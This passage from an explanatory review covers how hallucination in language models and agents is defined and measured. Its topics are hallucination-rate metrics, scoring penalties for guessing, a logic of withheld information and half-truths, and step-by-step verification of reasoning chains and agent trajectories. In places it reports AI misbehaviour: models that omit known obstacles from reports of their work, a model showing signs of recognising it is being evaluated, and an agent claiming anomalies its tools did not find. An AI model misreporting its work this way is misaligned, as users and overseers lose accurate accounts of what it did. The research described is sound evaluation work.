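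Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra is at the other extreme, with a hallucination rate of 59%. It had the second-highest accuracy, so it presumably answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. If so, it answered roughly a fifth of all questions incorrectly.

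A model can have a low rate on this measure even when most of its answers are wrong. In the original tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. GPT-5 had a much worse hallucination rate of 81%, but it answered 39% of questions correctly and 49% incorrectly. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit work with search tools, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer.

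The unusual denominator has already caused confusion. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which under that definition would add up to 142% of its answers. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. This explains how the model could rank first on both accuracy and net score in the rankings reported by Artificial Analysis (2025) despite such a high hallucination rate.

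There is a good argument for the hallucination rate's denominator, though. If a benchmark's developers remove questions that a model answers correctly, wrong answers become a larger share of all questions and of attempted questions, but the hallucination rate stays the same. It therefore depends less than the other two measures on how many easy questions a test includes.

The rate still depends on the difficult questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily a regression, because Artificial Analysis revised the question set between the two measurements.

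### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks reward it. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or declining to answer earns none, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it names a date. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

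OpenAI reported results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Ranking them by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Deducting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

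q − k(1 − q)

which is above zero only if q is greater than k / (1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model with well-calibrated confidence can decide when to answer. "Only answer if you are confident" is less precise, since a model that is 60% sure can't tell whether that is enough.

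The net score of AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. When Jackson and colleagues first tested 36 models, only three scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. They regard this as a limitation of the metric but a rare case in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. A benchmark still needs to report accuracy as well, because a program that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% but is useless.

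Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model performance. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. With these weights, a guess raises a model's expected score only if it is likely enough to be correct. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40, guessing at one of the 40 with probability q of being correct has an expected gain of 0.10 × q/100 from accuracy and an expected loss of 0.05 × (1 − q)/40 from the hallucination rate. The gain is larger if q is above 56%. For a model that answers 80 correctly and declines 20, the threshold rises to 71%, because each wrong answer then adds 1/20 to the hallucination rate instead of 1/40.

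Liu and colleagues argue that abstention is a limited remedy. They imagine an agent that fails to notice the "Submit" button on a web page. If well calibrated, the agent might report that it is unsure how to finish the task, which would avoid a false statement, but the task would still fail. Declining replaces a hallucination with an omission, which is usually an improvement. Whether it is the best possible response depends on whether the model could have found the answer, which an abstention rate does not measure.

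### Omissions that mislead

When a model answers "I don't know", readers at least know that something is missing, but other omissions leave them with a false belief. Van Deemter analyses these omissions using the logic of beliefs, desires and intentions, which can express what a hearer will infer from what a speaker communicates. The definitions are slightly modified from *A Logical Account of Lying* (2010) by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig.

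Let C(q) mean that the speaker communicates q to the hearer, and B(q) that the hearer believes q. A speaker *withholds information* q if

¬C(q), B(q → C(q)), and q is true

Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast whose sentences may all be true but which does not mention a hurricane. Listeners believe the forecast would mention a hurricane if one were coming, so they conclude that none is coming and stay at home.

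The middle condition matters most. Whether leaving out a fact counts as an omission depends on what readers expect the text to cover. A pollen forecast that doesn't mention the hurricane misleads nobody, because nobody expects it to cover hurricanes.

In a *half-truth*, the speaker communicates something true, p, from which the hearer infers something false, r:

C(p), ¬C(r), B(p → r), p is true, and r is false

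Van Deemter repeats an example in which a man boasts of his permanent position at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. Here p is "he has a permanent position", and r might be "his job is secure". The basketball report that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team has the same structure.

Neither formula includes an intention, although the logic can express one. An evaluator can therefore apply them to generated text without deciding whether the language model meant to mislead anyone. Similarly, a forecaster who forgot to mention the hurricane can still misinform listeners.

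However, the definitions do not provide an automatic test. Van Deemter notes that no existing NLI system could detect withheld information or half-truths. A withheld fact is missing from the text being evaluated, and the evaluator may not have another text that contains it. The forecast also omits an unlimited number of true statements, including the date of Curie's birth. A program would have to pick out the few omitted statements that listeners would expect to hear and check whether they are true. To detect half-truths, it would have to predict what readers will infer from each sentence.

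Van Deemter suggests asking annotators to apply the two categories to essays, and expects them to disagree substantially. A list of required facts avoids part of the problem because whoever writes it decides in advance what the reader would expect. A physician who writes the criterion "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" has in effect decided that a patient would expect that warning. Checking whether the answer contains the warning is then an ordinary entailment test.

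### Obstacles that models do not report

Withholding information has become a practical concern now that models carry out long tasks and summarise the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces the card's main findings, including that both new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. All three models performed similarly on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes the finding about omissions to two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle.

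This closely fits the definition of withholding. Let q be "a file was missing, so part of the work could not go ahead". The user assumes the model would mention such a problem, reads a report that doesn't, and concludes that all went well. A check of the report's claims could find them all true. The word "known" also matters, because a model that never noticed the missing file would have made a different mistake.

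Testers can measure this kind of omission by removing the file themselves. They then know q before the model starts and only have to check whether the report mentions it, whereas a user who receives the same report does not know to look for q. The tests may also understate the problem, since Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

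OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but it is unclear how often the models omit things that the instructions do not cover. Artificial Analysis found a broader decline in completeness when it tested GPT-6.2 Sol on questions about software. The model scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol because it was more likely to leave out key facts. OpenAI advertises that the new models need fewer output tokens, which may explain some of the omissions.

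## Generation in several steps

A model that carries out a long task writes plans, notes and summaries, each of which becomes part of the input to the next step. Even a short answer may come after pages of reasoning. Van Deemter's classes compare one input with one output, so an evaluator can apply them to a sequence of steps only if the verdicts on individual steps combine into a verdict on the whole sequence.

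### Chains of entailment

In logic, some of them do, because entailment is transitive:

if A ⊨ B and B ⊨ C, then A ⊨ C

Suppose one program turns the restaurant facts into "x is an affordable Italian restaurant", a second shortens this to "x is an Italian restaurant", and a third shortens that to "x is a restaurant". Each output follows from its input, so the last sentence follows from the facts, but it omits the price and the cuisine. Testing each step in the other direction shows where they were lost, because the second sentence does not entail the first and the third does not entail the second.

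If one step is faulty, the final text is no longer guaranteed to be sound, but it may still be sound by luck. If the first program adds "veggie" and the second removes it, the first output is too strong but the final text matches the facts. Similarly, "x is a Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the facts but entails "x is a restaurant", which is true.

Language models do not always respect transitivity. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions a question-answering model, Macaw, that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) found that NLI models of the time also did not consistently draw inferences that combine two simpler ones. When such a model is used to judge a text, its verdict can depend on how many steps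 the evaluator asks it to take at once.

### New premises and uncertain steps

Many chains also take in information that was not in the original input. Suppose a system starts with the restaurant data I, searches the web, and finds a page E that says x has a terrace. The output O is "x is an Italian restaurant with a terrace":

I ⊭ O, but I ∪ E ⊨ O

The system has made no error, and the evaluator only has to add the page to the reference source. This becomes harder if, according to the page, x now serves sushi, because the evaluator must then decide which source takes precedence. It is harder still if the mention of the terrace comes from the model's training, because there is no page to add.

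A step may also be only probably correct. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sarah, who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. An entailment model might assign a probability of 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. This passes a threshold of 0.5, but small doubts add up over a chain. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.97 of being supported, and errors are independent, all ten are supported with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. After 23 steps, the probability is below one half.

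Errors are not independent in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied tasks in which a model has to keep track of an exact state, such as the order of a list after a series of swaps. Models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one.

The probability of completing ten steps without an error is about 0.73. It depends only on the 3.1% error rate, because every step in an error-free chain follows a correct one. The 8.9% rate affects how many further mistakes a model makes after its first.

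It is also unclear how far one error causes the next. In Guo and colleagues' own model of the process, errors become more frequent as a chain gets longer, so a step that follows an error is more likely to be late and difficult. If the figures combine stronger and weaker models, that would also widen the gap in error rates between steps that follow an error and steps that don't.

One of their examples shows why the word "error" needs care here. A model has to rearrange the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5.

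| Step | Correct list | List the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first and second numbers | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 |
| Swap the second and third numbers | 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |
| Swap the third and fourth numbers | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 |

In the third step, the model correctly swapped two numbers in a list that was already wrong. Correct swaps can never repair such a list, so if inherited mistakes counted, the error rate after a wrong step would be close to 100%. The 8.9% therefore presumably includes only new mistakes.

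Tools can prevent many of these mistakes. Without tools, GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the list puzzles that needed at most ten moves but only 6.6% of those that needed more than 50. With access to a solver program, it solved 94.2% and 82.3% on the same two groups. The solver replaces dozens of unreliable steps with a single reliable one. Unlike a web search, it adds no new information about the puzzle, since the solution already follows from the starting list and the rules.

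### Opposite verdicts on the same step

The third step in the list passes if the evaluator checks it against the previous step, but fails if they check it against the original puzzle. You et al. show the same effect with artificial logic puzzles called ClaimTrees. In one puzzle, the model has the symbol D8 and a set of rules for deriving one symbol from another. The table gives an entailment model's scores for four consecutive steps, where 1 means the step follows from the premises.

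| Step | Premises: rules, D8 and all earlier steps | Premises: rules and D8 only | Is the step sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive H3 from VD | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| Derive AZ from H3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Derive SG from AZ | 0.00 | 0.00 | no, because there is no such rule |
| Derive C6 from SG | 1.00 | 0.00 | no, because SG is unsound |

The two scores disagree on the first and last steps. In the last step, both scores are correct, because C6 follows from SG but SG does not follow from the puzzle. In the first step, the score of 0.00 is wrong. Five rules lead from D8 to H3, so the original puzzle entails H3, but the entailment model failed to detect this in a single pass.

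The reverse can happen when a summary omits information. If the summary leaves out the word "affordable" and a later step restores it, the original data support the word but the summary does not.

### Native and accumulation errors

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give separate names to new and inherited mistakes. They first identify the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps from which one can verify it. A step is then

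- *correct* if it contains no mistake and all its premises are correct;
- a *native error* if it contains a mistake of its own, such as a miscalculation;
- an *accumulation error* if it follows validly from its premises but at least one of them is incorrect.

In the list example, the second step is a native error and the third is an accumulation error.

Mukherjee and colleagues first had a language model link each step of a solution to its premises. The model then checked the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a program followed the links and marked every step that was valid but had a faulty premise as an accumulation error. They compared this method with giving the model the whole solution up to the step being checked and asking it to choose a label.

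Both methods were tested on a small Llama model's solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. The table shows, for each of two models, the share of steps it labelled correctly in wrong solutions to school-level problems.

| Model and method | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
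| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Detection of accumulation errors improved most, partly because the model only has to find the native errors, and the program then identifies the accumulation errors that depend on them. However, if the model misses a native error, the program can also miss the accumulation errors that follow from it. Checking each step against only its premises also produced more false alarms.

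Mukherjee and colleagues report overall gains in accuracy of 6 to 16 percentage points, although the smallest Llama model lost about 5 points on competition-level problems. The reference labels came from another OpenAI model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers examined 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

An accumulation error can be true. "x is a restaurant" would be one if its only premise were the mistaken "x is a Norwegian restaurant". The step may even have a sound justification that the links leave out. If it follows independently from step 2 and from step 5, the smallest set of premises might contain only step 2. A mistake in step 2 would then make it an accumulation error, although step 5 supports it.

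### Admitting only sound claims

You and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called ARES, which does not link steps to particular premises. It keeps a growing set of accepted claims and tests each new claim against the whole set:

1. Start with the base claims, which are the facts and rules given in the task.
2. Have an entailment model estimate the probability that the accepted claims entail the next claim.
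3. Add the claim to the accepted set with that probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times and average the estimates for each claim.

Let S be a possible set of accepted claims, Pr(S) the probability of arriving at that set, and E(S, c) the estimated probability that S entails the next claim c. The score of c is

τ(c) = Σ Pr(S) × E(S, c)

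where the sum covers all possible sets S. Suppose each of ten steps follows from the one before with a probability of 0.97 and has no other support. A check against all earlier steps gives the tenth step a score of 0.97. ARES gives it 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, because the tenth step has support only in the runs that accepted the other nine.

In the ClaimTrees example, ARES scored the four steps 0.79, 0.82, 0.00 and 0.00, correctly separating the sound steps from the unsound ones. C6 had no support after ARES discarded SG.

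The table compares ARES with three simpler methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps, and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | ARES | Check against all earlier steps | Check against base claims only | Judge the whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning chains) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
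| CaptainCookRecipes (recipes with something missing) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic puzzles) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

ARES has a clear advantage on ClaimTrees, a set of puzzles that You and colleagues designed to contain inherited errors, and it kept a score of at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps. On the two existing datasets, at least one simpler method did about as well, which You and colleagues attribute to the limited spread of errors there and to incomplete labels. Artificial errors may also be easier to find. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests on school-level problems, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly when the mistakes were planted and 65% when they were genuine.

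ARES has a narrow statistical guarantee. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 runs are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its exact value with a probability of at least 90%. But the exact value itself depends on the entailment model, so a poor model gives poor scores. With the small model Qwen3-4B, ARES came first on only one of the four datasets.

ARES also assumes that the base claims are true and complete. If a model adds a correct fact partway through its reasoning, ARES will reject that fact unless the base claims entail it. For an open-ended question, someone would therefore have to choose the base claims first, which raises the same problem as choosing a reference source.

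### Research agents

An agent is a system in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts on the results. Researchers call the record of its steps a trajectory. In the HalluHard conversations, some wrong references from a first answer reappeared in later answers. An agent has many more opportunities to build on its own mistakes.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined agents that search the web repeatedly and then write a report. They call their classification PING, after its four categories:

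- *Propagation*: the agent bases a later action on a claim it hallucinated earlier.
- *Intent*: the agent misinterprets the request or neglects part of it, for example by ignoring "full-time" in a search for jobs.
- *Noise-induced*: the agent retrieves relevant evidence but fails to use it.
- *Grounding*: the agent makes a claim that no retrieved source supports (fabrication) or cites a source that does not support it (misattribution).

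Only the last category closely resembles hallucination in data-to-text generation, with the retrieved pages as the input. It includes both statements that contradict the pages and statements that the pages don't support, so a true statement from the model's memory counts as a fabrication. Noise-induced hallucination is a kind of omission. Zhan and colleagues group the retrieved passages by content and rank the groups by relevance to the request. They use this ranking in place of a list of required facts, and penalise an agent for ignoring highly ranked groups while using lower-ranked ones.

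Their program splits each trajectory into claims and actions, and the request into requirements. If the retrieved pages do not support a claim the agent made during its research, the program compares that claim only with earlier claims that had support, so, as in ARES, one unsupported claim cannot justify another.

The benchmark has 100 tasks. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and they altered the other 25 so that they have no answer. The rates below are therefore not typical of everyday use.

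| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Actions that deviate from the request | Requirements neglected | Actions built on hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

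Propagation is rare by this measure, yet Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" and consider propagation a main cause of failure. These findings are compatible because the last column counts only actions, while their analysis of the domino effect also includes claims that follow from earlier false claims. In that analysis, more than 57% of the errors that led to others in Gemini and OpenAI's agents occurred in the first third of the trajectory. But the claims were linked using an NLI model, and a claim entails any later repetition of itself, so some of the errors counted as propagated may only repeat an earlier one.

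### Finding the step responsible

If a trajectory ends in a wrong answer, a developer will want to know where it first went wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, collected 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps. They count a trajectory as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, which applied to 443 of them. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

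t* = the smallest t for which y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*

Here y(τ) is the answer that trajectory τ produced, y* is the right answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory after correcting step t and rerunning the later steps.

This definition depends on whether a step caused the failure, whereas ARES checks whether the step is supported. A trajectory with a false intermediate step but a correct answer therefore contains no hallucination under this definition. If a trajectory contains two independent mistakes, the definition may not identify any step, because correcting one mistake leaves the other in place. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a second attempt could succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. In practice, human annotators traced each error back to its apparent origin, with suggestions from language models. They initially agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of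 cases and settled the rest by discussion.

Thirteen models then tried to find the same steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41.1%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models found 11.6% of these on average, and the best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found 19.4%. These models are no longer current, and the selection of trajectories also put some of them at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict, and then tested those four on the rest.

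Showing the trajectory one step at a time, and stopping at the first error, raised GPT-5's score from 32.7% to 42.7% but more than tripled the number of tokens used. The score probably improved partly because the model did not see later steps that made the mistake look plausible.

### A definition for industrial agents

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, studied teams of agents that monitor industrial equipment. One team had to find out whether the water flow in a cooling unit had shown anomalies in a particular week. The first agent downloaded the sensor data and confirmed that they included the water flow. A second ran a program to detect anomalies, which returned nothing. A third agent, assigned to summarise the work, nevertheless reported that "anomalies were detected".

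Their formal definition of hallucination applies to each thought or action g. Let E be the results of all earlier steps, K the task specification (its goals, constraints and permitted scope) and R the role of the agent. With the source written on the left, g is a hallucination if

E ⊭ g, or K ⊭ g, or R ⊭ g

The symbol has a broader meaning here than in logic. Everything in g must be contained in the source or follow from it, and g must also satisfy any constraints in the source.

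Because of the word "or", g has to pass all three tests, and few useful steps can. In the chiller example, the first action requested data for Chiller 6 for the right week. These details came from the task, but there are no earlier results at the first step, so E is empty and the action fails the first test. The second action opened the downloaded file. The file's name came from the results of the first step, not the task specification, so this action fails the second test.

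The formula would also flag general engineering knowledge that appears in neither the sensor readings nor the task specification. For example, an agent might reason that too little cooling water can make a chiller overheat, a fact that neither input need contain. Ding and colleagues created a separate category for this kind of statement in summarisation.

A more workable definition would combine the sources before testing a claim c, and would include any background knowledge B that the evaluator accepts:

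c is unsupported if E ∪ K ∪ B ⊭ c

The evaluator would then check separately whether each action complies with the task and the agent's role. Badave and colleagues gave their automatic judge instructions that are already closer to this, describing a hallucination as something not grounded in the "prompt, observations, or available tools", contradicted by known information, or based on inconsistent or fabricated reasoning. The flaw in the formula may therefore not have affected the labels.

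Human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of 224 trajectories (68.3%) and sorted them into five types:

- *factual*, a claim that the data contradict
- *referential*, a mention of an earlier result or object that does not exist
- *logical*, a conclusion that does not follow from its premises
- *procedural*, a skipped or invented step, or a false claim to have completed one
- *scope*, an action or claim outside the agent's role, even if its content is correct

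Badave and colleagues label the chiller report both procedural and factual. The factual label does not fit their definition, because an empty result does not contradict the claim that there were anomalies. In van Deemter's terms, the report lacks support and belongs in class 3a.

They also trained an NLI model to detect hallucinations, with the earlier steps as the premise and the current step as the hypothesis. This method is close to Dušek and Kasner's test for data-to-text generation, but it worked poorly, with an F1 score of 0.56. Labelling every trajectory as hallucinated would have scored 0.81. One likely reason is the small training set. Another is that a sensible next action rarely follows logically from the earlier ones, so a neutral verdict is weak evidence that the action is a mistake.

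A prompted language model did better, with an F1 of 0.86. It scored 0.78 on procedural hallucinations but only 0.26 on logical ones and 0.22 on referential ones.

### Bad plans and ignored instructions

Researchers disagree about whether all such failures are hallucinations. Zhan and colleagues include neglected requirements, AgentHallu includes failing to call a necessary tool, and Badave and colleagues include skipped steps. Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination relative to a declared reference world, would exclude all three unless the agent also has a false belief about its environment.

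The paper's example is an agent that has to click the "Submit" button on a payment page. The page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the agent says it will click "Submit". This is a hallucination because it implies that the button exists. If the agent had known what both buttons did and pressed "Cancel", it would have made a planning error. If it had understood the page but pursued some other goal, it would have failed to follow its instructions.

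The logical case for this distinction is strong. A plan can disobey the instruction "Find me a full-time job" but cannot contradict it, and the same is true of a model that translates a text when asked to summarise it. The remedies also differ, since a more accurate description of the page may help an agent that tries to use buttons that don't exist, but not one that ignores its instructions. If every bad decision counted as a hallucination, the hallucination rate would be a failure rate and would no longer indicate how far to believe what the agent writes.

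However, a bad choice by the system can also leave the user with a false belief. Someone who asks for full-time jobs and receives a list of part-time ones will probably assume that they are full-time. Under Reiter's definition, which includes anything that misleads the reader, that list could count as a hallucination. It can also be hard to tell a bad choice from a factual error. An agent that presses "Cancel" may have chosen the wrong action, or it may have misidentified the button as the one that submits the payment, and the action looks the same in both cases.

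These are good reasons to look for all the failures in one audit, but not to give them one name. Zhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent fabricated more claims than Salesforce's (14.6% against 10.6%) but neglected far fewer requirements (4.2% against 28.5%). A single rate would hide this difference, and Zhan and colleagues advise against adding their categories together to compare agents.

An agent's statements about its own work can still be checked for truth. If it ignores "full-time" but says that it searched only for full-time jobs, its claim about its trajectory is false, so it is a hallucination even on the narrow definition. If it says nothing about how it searched, the fault is an omission, as when OpenAI's models left obstacles out of their reports. Badave and colleagues' procedural type combines skipping a step with claiming to have completed it, and only the second is a false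 claim.
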